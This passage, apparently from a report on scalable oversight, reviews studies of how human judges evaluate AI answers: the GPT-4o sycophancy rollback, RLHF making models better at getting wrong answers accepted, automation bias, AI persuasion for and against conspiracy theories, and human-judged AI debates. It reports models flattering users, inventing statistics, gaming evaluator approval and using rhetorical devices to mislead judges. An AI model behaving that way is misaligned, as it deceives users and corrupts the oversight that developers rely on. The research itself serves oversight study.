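Developers have trained models to win these votes. In April 2025 Meta entered an experimental version of its Llama 4 Maverick model on Chatbot Arena. The site's operators said in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that it was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and that Meta should have made this clearer. This version was among the models that fell in the rankings when Arena corrected for emoji and tone.

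Later that month, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI said that such ratings can favour agreeable answers, and that the update's changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

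This is evidence from a product with a very large number of users that ratings can push a model towards telling people what they want to hear. It does not isolate the effect of the ratings, because the update also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and more recent data. OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

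User preferences also did not reveal the problem before release. OpenAI had tried the update on a small share of users, who seemed to like it when their ratings, choices and usage were compared with those for the old version. Its other tests of behaviour generally looked good too, but none measured sycophancy. Some of its expert testers said the model felt slightly off, though OpenAI had not specifically asked them to look for flattery. OpenAI released the update despite the testers' impressions because users approved of it.

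The rollout finished on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday, after watching early use and feedback, OpenAI had decided the behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. User feedback, which had helped cause the fault, also helped reveal it, but only after the update had reached everyone.

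## Experiments in which one AI makes the case

Votes on deployed chatbots show which answers people like, but researchers seldom know which of those answers were right. In an experiment, they can pick questions with known answers, have an AI system argue for a particular answer, and count how often people accept a wrong one. In the simplest experiments, a single AI system argues to the judge, with no opponent to point out its mistakes.

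### Wrong answers before and after RLHF

Wen and colleagues tested whether RLHF makes a model better at fooling people. They used RLHF to train two language models of about 7 billion parameters each, then asked people to check answers written before and after the training. The evaluators did not know which version had written each answer.

One task used QuALITY, a reading test. The model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it, and wrote an argument for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, saw the passage and the argument and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. Few people could read the whole passage in that time. The other task used APPS, a set of programming problems. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could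 run the program and write their own tests. Evaluators earned more for correct verdicts, for example $3 instead of $1.50 on a reading question.

For the reading questions, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models, one fitted to the verdicts of people who had judged similar arguments without a time limit and the other to votes from Chatbot Arena. They had too few human ratings of programs to fit a reward model, so they rewarded a program if it passed the two simplest tests for its problem. This rule imitated their evaluators, who had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot.

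| Task and source of the reward | Wrong answers accepted, before RLHF | Wrong answers accepted, after RLHF | All verdicts in error, before | All verdicts in error, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

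The figures for accepted wrong answers cover only questions that both versions of the model got wrong. The paper's abstract reports increases of 24.1% for reading and 18.3% for programming, but these are percentage points. Evaluators accepted wrong answers about 60% more often in both cases. Overall approval rose by 6 to 14 points while correctness barely changed, so a developer who looked only at approval would have thought the models had improved.

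On the reading questions, evaluators accepted 41% of wrong answers before the training and 65% afterwards. If every wrong answer were equally convincing, a developer who went with the majority of 101 evaluators would have accepted about 3% of wrong answers before the training and nearly all of them afterwards.

Checking the evidence would have exposed some of these answers. Both versions of the model invented evidence, but evaluators found the trained model's inventions more convincing. In one case, the trained model made up statistics about the economic benefits of open-access publishing, and an evaluator wrote, "Agree! statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct." The passage was on the same screen, so the evaluator could have checked it for the figures. Other arguments quoted the passage selectively or contained a subtle mistake about cause and effect, and a judge could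 not catch these problems by confirming that a quotation was genuine.

The programmers did run tests, but the trained model's programs often passed them. One wrong program passed all four tests that a programmer wrote but only 26.8% of the tests in the original benchmark. The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read, so the programmers relied more on their tests.

Neither carelessness nor a few gullible evaluators can explain the results. Evaluators used the full three minutes on reading questions for both versions of the model, and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained version. Between 71% and 90% of them made more errors after the training, depending on the task and reward. When Wen and colleagues trained models with a reward for being correct, the models became more accurate and evaluators' acceptance of wrong answers rose much less, so the flawed reward was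 responsible for most of the effect.

The models were small by current standards, and Wen and colleagues did not test longer time limits or compare more and less capable evaluators. More time might help a lot on the reading questions, where evaluators could barely skim the evidence. The programming reward was also artificial, although it matched the evaluators' verdicts almost as well as those verdicts matched one another. Developers who can run a complete set of tests would not need to reward a program for passing just two, so the programming result is most relevant to code that nobody can test thoroughly.

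### Judges who know the model is usually right

People who oversee a capable model will normally know that it is right more often than not. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied how people judge answers when they know this. They were concerned about two biases. Automation bias is the tendency to assume that a machine's answer is correct and pay too little attention to contrary information. Confirmation bias is the more general tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes.

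In their first study, 192 people recruited online each answered four two-choice questions, one on each of contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants made a first guess, questioned GPT-3.5 about the problem, and then gave a final answer. They could not consult anything else. The researchers told participants that the model was right most of the time but not always. It had answered three of each person's four questions correctly when the researchers asked it directly.

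Participants were right 55% of the time before the conversation and 71% afterwards. The model alone scored 75%, so participants would have done better by copying its answers. They reached the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases in which the model's own answer was wrong. But based on their average score, they missed the right answer in about 103 of the 576 cases in which the model had it.

Recchia and colleagues read the 72 conversations in which people succeeded despite the model's error. In 20 of them, the model had switched to supporting the right answer. In another 40, participants caught the model contradicting itself or worked out the answer by asking in several ways. Contradictions are useful clues for a judge who doesn't know the subject, but training can remove them. Wen and colleagues found that their original model sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other,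 while the trained model argued for wrong answers more consistently.

Half of Recchia and colleagues' participants also read an argument from the model for each answer before they questioned the model. Reading the arguments did not significantly improve their overall accuracy, but it made them more accurate where the model was wrong, with no matching loss where it was right. Recchia and colleagues had not planned that comparison. Because these participants moved less strongly towards the model's answer, which was usually right, their stated probabilities were somewhat less accurate.

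The second study let people do research. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers, who each answered 48 questions on similar subjects over several weeks. For each question, they gave an initial probability, read an answer and explanation from GPT-4, and then searched the web for about 20 minutes without using chatbots. They earned $17.50 per question. As in the first study, GPT-4 was right 75% of the time, and participants knew that it was usually but not always right.

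After their research, participants were more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, although their confidence rose less than when it was right. This also happened in a later group that earned a $15 bonus for each correct answer. These participants had the time, money and permission to consult other sources, which raters often lack, but doing so still made many of them more confident in a wrong answer. Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants may have become more confident whenever they found support for any part of the explanation. A rater who takes the World Health Organization's advice on boiling as support for the whole well-water answer makes the same mistake.

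It is harder to show that the AI's answer caused this. The questions that GPT-4 got wrong may also be ones on which web pages mislead a beginner. Ten other people researched the questions without seeing any AI answer and were right 73% of the time, much like those who had seen one. Similar averages don't rule out confirmation bias, since following GPT-4 would help on some questions and hurt on others. A better test would be whether people who had not seen GPT-4's answers also became confident in the same wrong answers.

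The spread of scores does suggest that participants relied on the model. The scores of those who saw GPT-4's answers clustered close to its own 75%, with a standard deviation of 4 to 6 points. Among the ten who did not see them, the standard deviation was 12 points. Two of the ten scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who had the AI's help, and two scored only 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few to establish a pattern, but one would expect this kind of difference if an AI adviser moves the scores of both good and bad researchers towards its own.

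Half of the 106 had also received a list of questions to research, written by GPT-4 to help them check its answer. They scored 73%, compared with 74% for the rest. Experts thought only about 40% of the suggested questions were likely to help.

### Deferring as a user and as an overseer

Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed one of the more encouraging results in scalable oversight. Bowman and colleagues reported in 2022 that people who could talk to a language model outperformed both the model alone and people working alone. This held on QuALITY and MMLU, a collection of exam questions from many subjects. They suggested that people succeeded partly by cross-examining the model.

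In the MMLU data, however, people who answered correctly had sent an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who answered incorrectly. The difference was larger in a replication (3.6 versus 5.8). Recchia and colleagues think many participants may have answered from their own knowledge when they could and otherwise accepted what the model told them. This is plausible, but hard questions could also cause both longer conversations and more mistakes. On QuALITY, the number of messages had no clear relationship with accuracy, so the explanation may not apply there.

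This simple strategy can produce good scores. Suppose a person knows the answers to 40% of a set of two-choice questions and guesses the rest, which gives a score of 70%. A model is right 75% of the time, and its mistakes are unrelated to what the person knows. If the person answers the 40% they know and copies the model on the others, their score is

0.40 + 0.60 × 0.75 = 0.85

The person has beaten both the model's score and their own unaided score without examining any arguments. Suppose instead that the model still scores 75% but knows everything the person knows. It then gets right the 40% of questions the person knows, and its other 35 percentage points come from the remaining questions. The combined score is only 75%, because the person has nothing to add. The benefit depends on the person knowing things the model doesn't, and there will be fewer of those as models become more capable.

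Combining people with AI often fails to help even now. Recchia and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues (2024), in which the combination did worse on average than the better of the two alone. When the AI was better than the people, the combination usually did worse than the AI alone.

A user in that position should often defer to the model. Someone who would be right 55% of the time alone gains 20 percentage points by copying a model that is right 75% of the time. For most everyday questions this is sensible, like believing a pharmacist.

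If an AI model answers correctly 75% of the time, an overseer who approves every answer is also right 75% of the time. But the overseer gives correct and incorrect answers the same verdict, so a reward model fitted to those verdicts learns nothing about which answers are correct. If the answering model improves to 95%, the overseer's accuracy also rises to 95%, but they still catch no errors.

How much more often an overseer accepts right answers than wrong ones is a better measure than accuracy. In Recchia and colleagues' first study, the counts imply that people sided with the model on about 82% of the questions it got right and 63% of those it got wrong, ignoring ties. Their verdicts therefore carried some information, but a difference of about 20 points is much less impressive than 71% accuracy sounds. When correctness affects the verdict this little, a modest preference for confident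 prose or long lists of sources can outweigh it.

An overseer who decides before seeing the model's answer can be more useful, even if no more accurate. The ten people who worked without AI were right 73% of the time. If their mistakes were independent of GPT-4's, they would disagree with it on 73% of the questions it got wrong, and answers on which they agreed would be right 89% of the time. They would also disagree with it on 27% of the questions it got right, so someone would have to investigate many false alarms. Real mistakes are unlikely to be fully independent, because the same questions are often hard for both people and models, but seeing the model's answer first reduces whatever independence there is.

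### Whether judges learn from a bad record

A judge who can't evaluate a claim might still notice that its source has often been wrong, and trust it less. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested whether people do this. Students answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, then discussed five of them with an AI adviser for up to five minutes each. The researchers told the adviser, GPT-4.5, to argue for an assigned answer and allowed it to make things up. The students knew that it might not always be correct.

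On the first four questions, the adviser argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. On the fifth, it always argued against the participant's original answer. Only some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation. The table compares how often people switched to the adviser's answer on the fifth question.

| Participant's original answer to the fifth question | Feedback after each question? | Adviser had been right four times | Adviser had been wrong four times |
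|---|---|---|---|
| Very unsure, right or wrong | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| Very unsure, right or wrong | No | 90% | 89% |
| Confident and right | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Confident and right | No | 38% | 48% |

With feedback, people trusted the unreliable adviser less. Without it, the adviser's record made no significant difference, even though participants could have become suspicious after four wrong arguments in a row. The 61% in the top row is less dramatic than it looks, because these participants were so unsure of their first answers that about 40% would have switched by chance. The bottom row is more worrying because those participants started out 95% confident, on average, in a correct answer, and nearly half of those who spoke to the consistently wrong adviser abandoned it.

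These results suggest that many people would use a source's track record if they had one, but raters often don't have one. When a developer asks for a rating because nobody knows the right answer, nobody can tell the rater afterwards whether their verdict was correct. A rater could work with the same model for months and still have little idea how often it had misled them. Mixing in questions with known answers, and telling raters how they did, would give them some of the feedback that helped Jones and colleagues' participants. That feedback would be less useful if the model were reliable on those questions but unreliable on the ones nobody can check.

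People's knowledge of the subject also matters. In their first conversation, before the adviser had any record, participants were asked about questions on which they felt confident. Those who disagreed with the adviser came round to its answer 84% of the time when it was true and 57% of the time when it was false. On the final questions in the first two experiments, where participants felt unsure, the adviser was equally persuasive whether it was right or wrong. People seem able to resist a false argument when they have some knowledge to test it against, which is when they least need an AI's help.

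In the third experiment, Jones and colleagues also gave some participants just one line from the AI saying which answer it considered correct. Only 17% of them accepted the wrong answer on the fifth question, compared with 42% of those who had a conversation. Deference to a machine therefore explains some of the effect, but most of it depended on the adviser explaining its answer. In a fourth experiment, people followed AI advisers 83% of the time and human advisers 65% of the time.

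### Judges who stop saying "I don't know"

A judge who is unsure can do the least harm by saying so, because a tie or a blank adds no false information to the training data. Random guesses do add errors, but these tend to cancel out. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, studied how access to an AI answer affects this choice. In five experiments, 3,132 people were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that their AI model nearly always got wrong.

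In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the time, compared with 6% for those who could ask the AI. The rate fell just as sharply in a later experiment where the AI's answer appeared unprompted. When nothing was at stake, people with access to AI answered 9.2% of questions correctly, compared with 27.5% for those without it. In the only experiment that measured confidence, average confidence rose from 29.6 to 75.9 on a 100-point scale.

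The drop in correct answers shows that the AI did more than supply answers people lacked; some people must have given up answers they knew or would have guessed correctly. Their trust may still have been reasonable. Participants had no particular reason to think that someone had chosen questions the AI would get wrong, and several stronger models answered most of them correctly. Marcoccia and colleagues removed the benefit of deferring to the AI, but participants still had their usual reasons for trusting an AI. The experiments used only one type of question and do not show how people would respond to advice that is usually right.

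Small payments for accuracy helped a little. In three of the experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and received nothing for declining. These participants generally asked for advice less often when they had the choice. In the fourth experiment, which reminded people of the payments before every question, payments raised the share of questions that people with AI declined from 2% to 8%, and the share they answered correctly from 11% to 16%. People without AI who were offered the same payments declined 41% of questions and answered 27% correctly. Marcoccia and colleagues cite earlier work in which holding people accountable for accuracy reduced automation bias. Their results fit that pattern, but most of the AI's effect remained.

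### Persuasion in both directions

Larger experiments have measured how much an AI can change people's opinions. The researchers tell the AI which side to take, and participants rate their agreement with a claim before and after talking to the AI.

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested whether the truth has an advantage in persuasion. They recruited 3,996 Americans, each of whom named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with an AI. In the first study, the AI was a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed. Belief in the theory fell by 12.1 points on a 100-point scale when the AI argued against it and rose by 13.6 points when the AI argued for it. The standard version of GPT-4o produced similar shifts, and its safeguards did little to stop it from arguing for conspiracies.

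True arguments did have some advantages. In the first study, 16% of people who heard the case against a theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for one. People who had come to doubt a theory were less willing to share posts supporting it. Those who had come to believe one were only slightly more willing to share such posts, and only with some models. Perhaps people are more careful when their reputation is involved. A rater's verdict is usually anonymous, so it doesn't affect the rater's reputation.

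Participants also rated the AI itself, which is closer to what a rater does. In the first study, they rated the arguments for conspiracies as stronger and more informative than those against. Across all four studies, though, a combined rating of the AI's arguments and manner slightly favoured the AI that argued against the theories. These ratings don't show a general preference for falsehood, but a developer couldn't have relied on them to detect that a model was misleading people.

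In the third study, Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Its power to promote conspiracies fell by about two-thirds, to 4.6 points, while its power to argue against them hardly changed. Part of the drop came from the 14.8% of conversations in which the model did not argue for the theory at all. In the rest, it was only 64% as effective as before.

Oversight has to work for models that might not obey such an instruction, because a developer who can rely on a model to obey it has less need for a judge. In a fourth study, obedience varied widely between models. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the conspiracy theories it was supposed to promote, and belief fell by 14 points. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 mostly complied, and raised belief by 16 to 23 points.

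Even the truthful version of GPT-4o could mislead people by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out their context. In the first two studies, the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims still increased belief in conspiracies by about 11 points. A judge who checked each of those claims against good sources would have found most of them well supported, so the judge would also need to ask what had been left out.

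In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with skilled people in 18,978 conversations. In the first of four studies, people discussed British policy questions by text with either an AI or a person. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. They shifted opinion by 8.3 points compared with a neutral conversation, and the AI shifted it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

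The AI seems to have won by supplying more information. It wrote an average of 294 words per reply with almost no delay, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. In a second study, Hackenburg and colleagues coached the debaters with a tool that showed what the AI would have said in their place, but this did not significantly improve their results. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. This is another sign that length is more than a surface cue. It also suggests that a human expert would struggle to argue against an unrestricted AI, at least in a text conversation where both are trying to persuade someone with little time.

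### From changed opinions to verdicts

These persuasion experiments do not measure how accurately people judge, because policy questions have no correct answer that experimenters could pay people for finding. Costello and colleagues chose people who were undecided, and a shift of 13 points on a 100-point scale may or may not change a verdict. People also heard only the side the researchers had assigned to the AI.

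Effects may be smaller outside experiments, where people can ignore a message or hear the other side later. Political campaigning had almost no average effect in the field experiments that Kalla and Broockman combined. However, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children. Paid raters are also more like participants in an experiment than like voters, because their job is to read what the AI writes.

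The experiments with known answers are better evidence about verdicts, and they suggest that paying for accuracy is not enough. Wen and colleagues paid evaluators twice as much for a correct verdict on a reading question, but the evaluators still accepted many wrong answers. Recchia and colleagues offered $15 for each correct answer, but people still became more confident in wrong answers. Larger payments might do more, but a developer can pay for accuracy only on questions where someone can establish the right answer.

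Another difference is that in most of these experiments researchers instruct the AI to persuade people, while developers usually want their models to be helpful and honest. Wen and colleagues gave no such instruction, but training on rewards meant to track human approval still made their models more misleading. The size of that effect could be quite different in current models, but the result shows that a model can get better at misleading people without being told to.

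After the AI had promoted a conspiracy theory, Costello and colleagues used a second conversation to correct its false claims. In the first study, this lowered belief by 19.2 points, leaving it 5.8 points below where it had started. People who had just been persuaded were therefore still open to a good rebuttal. But they had also learned that the first AI had misled them, and the correction came last. An honest opponent in a debate has to persuade the judge without either advantage.

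## Experiments with human judges of debates

An AI adviser with no opponent can leave out whatever would hurt its case, and the judge has to notice the omission alone. In a debate, the other side has a reason to point it out. Since 2022, researchers have tested whether this helps human judges. They usually take a question with two possible answers, one known to be right, assign a debater to each, and see which answer the judge picks. Judges' accuracy has ranged from about 50%, which is no better than chance, to 88%.

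### Debates about a story the judge has not read

The first experiments used QuALITY, the reading test on which Wen and colleagues later measured how often people accept wrong answers. The debaters know the story, while the judge has read only part of it or none. This set-up, called information asymmetry, imitates the gap in knowledge between a very capable AI system and its supervisor.

Alicia Parrish and colleagues ran two studies of debate with human judges in 2022 and found no benefit in either. In *Single-turn debate does not help humans answer hard reading-comprehension questions*, people read one argument for each answer. *Two-turn debate does not help humans answer hard reading comprehension questions* added a round of counter-arguments. People did about as well with no arguments, though in the first study they did better when they saw excerpts that someone had picked out of the story.

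*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) reported the first clear benefit. The researchers recruited 19 people, 12 of them from New York University's undergraduate debating team, as both debaters and judges. The debaters stood in for future AI systems that would argue better than the models of the time. The questions were about science-fiction stories, and the researchers kept only those that hurried readers usually got wrong and unhurried readers got right.

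The judge began each debate by saying how likely each answer seemed. Each debater wrote an opening statement without seeing the other's, and then they took turns replying. After each round, the judge could ask questions, and then either ended the debate or accepted a small penalty to hear more.

Judges were right in 84% of the debates between people and 74% of the consultancies with people. Debates also took fewer rounds, averaging 2.7 compared with 4.0 for consultancies. When a human consultant argued for the wrong answer, the judge accepted that answer 40% of the time.

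When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and consultants, judges were right 78% of the time in debates and 80% in consultancies, which was not a significant difference. Judges were right 87% of the time when GPT-4 argued for the wrong answer but only 74% when it argued for the right one, perhaps because they could tell when it was lying. This result is now mostly of historical interest, since Hackenburg and colleagues have found that newer models are more persuasive than champion debaters.

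Accuracy alone hides how badly consultancy served the judges. Michael and colleagues scored each judge with the formula

log₂(p) − 0.05t

where p is the probability the judge finally gave to the right answer and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. A judge who says 50% at the start and stops scores −1. Ending 90% sure of the right answer scores about −0.15 before the penalty, and ending 90% sure of the wrong answer scores about −3.3. Judges averaged −0.89 in debates between people and −1.24 in consultancies with people. They would have scored better in the consultancies by giving up at the start, even though they were right 74% of the time. If they had claimed 74% confidence every time, they would have averaged about −0.83 before the penalty. Four rounds cost only about 0.2, so much of their loss came from being too sure when they were wrong.

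The researchers also read through the sessions between people that ended in a wrong verdict, about two dozen consultancies and two dozen debates. In 52% of the failed consultancies, the judge never got the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In the failed debates, the most common problem was that the honest debater left out important evidence (46%). Judges also missed a clear argument from the honest debater (38%) or stopped after one round, before either side could reply to the other (25%). More skilled debaters would presumably make fewer mistakes when arguing honestly, though they would also lie more skilfully.

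Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used AI debaters on the same reading test and got even better results. Human judges were right 88% of the time after reading a debate, compared with 60% for people who had only the question. Making the debaters more persuasive improved judges' accuracy, as supporters of debate had hoped.

### What the quotation tool checked

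In both these successful experiments, software checked the debaters' quotations. Michael and colleagues let a debater write up to 750 characters a turn, of which 250 could be quotation. The software highlighted genuine extracts in yellow, so the judge knew the story contained those exact words. Khan and colleagues' software compared each quotation with the text and marked whether it matched.

In these experiments, the yellow highlight showed judges at a glance whether a quotation appeared in the source, which is much of what a fact checker would do. A rater who finds a quotation in a chatbot's answer would normally have to open the source and look for the words.

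Using short stories also meant that judges didn't need to ask who wrote the text or what the author stood to gain, because statements in a short story are, with few exceptions, true within that story. On the web, as in the well-water case, a genuine quotation can still be irrelevant or false.

The figures of 84% and 88% are therefore evidence that people can reason quite well from quotations somebody else has verified, but not that judges check where claims come from, because the protocol did that for them.

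Judges who heard only one side could still be misled when the quotations they saw were genuine. Human consultants quoted more than human debaters, about 402 new characters per round compared with 362. By the end, judges of consultancies had seen 5.8% of the story on average and judges of debates 3.5%, but the judges of debates were right more often. A consultant can mislead by choosing which genuine sentences to show, much as Costello and colleagues' AI did with accurate facts.

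These judges were also better prepared than a typical rater. Many had debated competitively, and all learned the right answer after each session, so they could find out which tricks had fooled them. The top half of the judges were right in at least 90% of the debates between people. Practice may also have affected the comparison with consultancy, because Michael and colleagues added consultancy in June 2023, four months after they started collecting debates.

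### Judges who start out with a wrong belief

The judges in Michael and colleagues' experiment had no opinion about the stories beforehand. In 91% of debates, they started between 45% and 55% sure of either answer. Michael and colleagues point out that debate might work less well on people who already hold a view.

In an experiment published in 2025, people with mainstream or skeptical views judged claims about COVID-19 and climate change after either a debate between two AI advisers or a conversation with one, called consultancy. Their verdicts were 4 to 10 points more accurate with debate than with consultancy. But people with mainstream views gained more from debate, up to 15.2 points on COVID-19 claims, while skeptics who had misjudged the claims gained 4.7.

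Carro and colleagues divided people in a similar way but chose subjects on which few people hold strong views, such as nuclear fusion, quantum computers and mirror-image molecules. Each participant judged only one debate, so they could not carry lessons from one debate to another. Participants first said which of two general statements they believed, for example that people have or have not built supersonic aircraft. They then answered a narrower question on the subject, read a debate about it between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and answered again. The study produced 507 human verdicts in total.

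One of these debates was about American policy in the 1970s. The correct statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights and so held back an existing market. The false one was that the government had paid for research into such flights and then decided they weren't viable. The honest debater pointed out that Concorde began carrying passengers in 1976. The dishonest debater replied that nobody had built a reliable supersonic airliner, and that a government cannot ban something that doesn't exist.

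Anyone who remembers Concorde can settle this at once, but other judges have little evidence for working out which debater is making things up. Carro and colleagues' debaters had no hidden text to quote from, no software checked their facts, and participants were instructed not to look anything up. Judging such a debate is much harder than judging highlighted extracts from a story.

Among 92 people who read a debate, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant gain. Nineteen people moved from the wrong answer to the right one and four moved the other way. Among 80 people who questioned a single consultant, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. They changed their minds more often than the debate readers did, but 16 switched to the right answer and 18 to the wrong one. Their average confidence still rose from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale, while the debate readers' rose from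 58 to 68.

The contrast is less sharp than it looks, partly because the debate group started ten points lower and so had more room to improve. Random guessing could also easily produce a final score of 57.6%, which is only seven people above half. On final accuracy alone, a gap this large between the groups would arise by chance about a quarter of the time.

Two other groups in the experiment read debates in the same way before discussing them, and their accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% and from 50.5% to 54.3%. Across all three groups, which had 324 people in total, accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%. Fifty-eight people switched to the right answer and 25 to the wrong one. This puts the benefit at about 10 points, which is smaller than the 16 in the headline comparison but much less likely to be due to luck.

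After the debate, Carro and colleagues also asked some participants a different question on the same subject. For example, a debate about the 1970s could be followed by a question about an accident in 2000. These participants' accuracy was 58.4%, almost the same as when the question matched the debate. That suggests some people had learned something about supersonic aircraft in general, although with 89 participants their accuracy was not significantly better than guessing.

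In the main comparison, accuracy rose most among people who held the false general belief, from 20.0% to 44.4%. Among those who held the true one, it rose from 61.7% to 70.2%. This is the reverse of the COVID-19 result, perhaps because people hold weaker beliefs about supersonic flight than about vaccines and change them more easily. People with the false belief still got the question wrong more often than right after hearing a debater explain the truth. The changes within each group were also not statistically significant, so the difference between the two experiments may be due to chance.

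### Votes, discussion and confidence

A developer could ask several people to judge the same debate. To test this, Carro and colleagues sorted their participants into 72 groups of three who had read the same debate, and took each group's majority answer as its verdict. Majorities were right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% afterwards. Weighting each vote in proportion to the voter's confidence raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%, the latter being the highest accuracy of any arrangement they tried with people.

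Most of that 19-point rise came from the debate, since both figures are votes. The effect of voting is the difference between groups and individuals after the debate. Carro and colleagues report that 61.3% of individuals who read a debate on the question they had to answer were right. Majority voting raised that by about one point, and weighting votes by confidence raised it by about four. If three judges were each right 61.3% of the time and made independent mistakes, their majority would be right about 67% of the time. The actual 62.5% is consistent with judges sharing some of their mistakes, though 72 groups are too few to be sure.

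Groups did badly when most of their members had started with a false general belief. After the debate, the confidence-weighted vote in these groups was right 44.4% of the time, compared with 86.1% in groups where most members had started with the true one.

Talking to each other didn't help the judges either. In the groups that discussed the debate, accuracy went from 63.0% before the discussion to 62.2% after it, but average confidence rose by about five points. People who spoke to a single consultant also became more confident without becoming more accurate.

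Confidence did partly predict accuracy immediately after a debate. People who were at least 75% confident were right 74% of the time. A developer could keep only the confident verdicts, but this would discard most of the data. At a threshold of 85%, accuracy was 75% and only 27.6% of verdicts remained. The method relies on confident people being right more often, which may stop being true when a debater is trying to make them confident.

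### Debates with a rhetorical device on one side

Carro and colleagues' debaters argued as well as they could within their instructions, but they were not told to exploit particular human weaknesses. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) gave one side of a debate a rhetorical device and measured how far verdicts moved towards that side.

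The experiments started from four detective stories about minor crimes such as a stolen necklace. One AI debater accused the real culprit, and the other accused an innocent suspect, chosen because readers of the original puzzles had often thought that person guilty. Participants read the debate but never the story. The instructions required the debaters to keep to the facts of the story, so they could differ only in how they interpreted those facts.

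Liu and colleagues tested four devices: verbosity, professional-sounding jargon, logical fallacies, and anchoring, in which a debater builds its case around what it said at the start. For each story they wrote one ordinary debate and 16 altered ones, with two versions of each device on each side, for a total of 68 debates. They left the other debater's words unchanged. The culprit's accuser used the device in half of the altered debates and the innocent suspect's accuser used it in the rest, so the researchers could separate its effect from the effect of being right.

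The analysis covered 369 people, who each judged one debate and earned a small bonus if their verdict was correct. On average, a device moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The side that spoke first won 66.9% of verdicts when it had the device and 49.7% when its opponent did. The 8.6-point estimate is half of this 17.2-point difference.

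No single device had a significant effect. The estimates ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for verbosity, but only about 75 people saw each device, and the differences between the estimates could easily be due to chance. The evidence for a general effect is therefore much stronger than the evidence for an effect of any particular device.

The verbosity result is also hard to attribute to style alone, because the researchers lengthened arguments by giving the debater an extra supporting reason. Judges may have been persuaded by that reason rather than by the length.

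Another puzzle is that the devices seem to have helped only the side that spoke second. In debates without devices, the first speaker won 70.8% of verdicts. Giving the first speaker a device did not raise that share, but giving one to the second speaker lowered it by 21 percentage points. Only 72 people judged the debates without devices, so the true share could be anywhere from about 60% to 81%. If it were near 60%, the devices would appear to have helped both sides about equally.

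Liu and colleagues also had six AI models judge every altered debate in advance. They kept a debate only if at least one model moved towards the side with the device and none moved away, and rewrote the rest until those passed too. The 8.6 points therefore come from arguments that had already swayed at least one model, and an ordinary wordy argument might have less effect. Devices that training had selected for their effect on people, over many more attempts, could be more persuasive than these.

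### Noticing the device

After giving their verdict, participants answered questions about whether either side had argued in a biased way. Of those who read an altered debate, 55% said they had noticed something, compared with 49% of those who read an ordinary debate, which contained no device. Only 30% of the altered-debate readers identified the side with the device, and 11% also named the kind of device.

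Judges who correctly identified the side that used the device had chosen that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Spotting the device may have made them discount the argument, or people who had already rejected a side may have been more willing to call it biased when asked afterwards.

Either way, these people were no better than the others at finding the culprit (52% correct, compared with 51%). The true side used the device as often as the false side, so marking down whichever side used it discounted good arguments along with bad ones. A rater who penalised the polished well-water answer for its confident tone would be right in that case, but would also penalise a correct answer with the same tone.

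Participants familiar with the particular device followed it just as often as those who weren't. Those who knew detective stories well were right 42% of the time, compared with 58% for those who didn't, although the difference was barely significant. People who said they were very confident in their verdict were right less than half the time, and more confident people were slightly more likely to side with the device. Weighting votes by confidence, which did best in Carro and colleagues' experiment, would probably have given the device slightly more influence here without improving accuracy.

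Checking sources would not have helped these judges either. Every debater was supposed to use only facts from the story, and the judges had no reason to doubt where those facts came from. They failed to reason well about the content and were misled by how the debaters selected, arranged and explained the facts.

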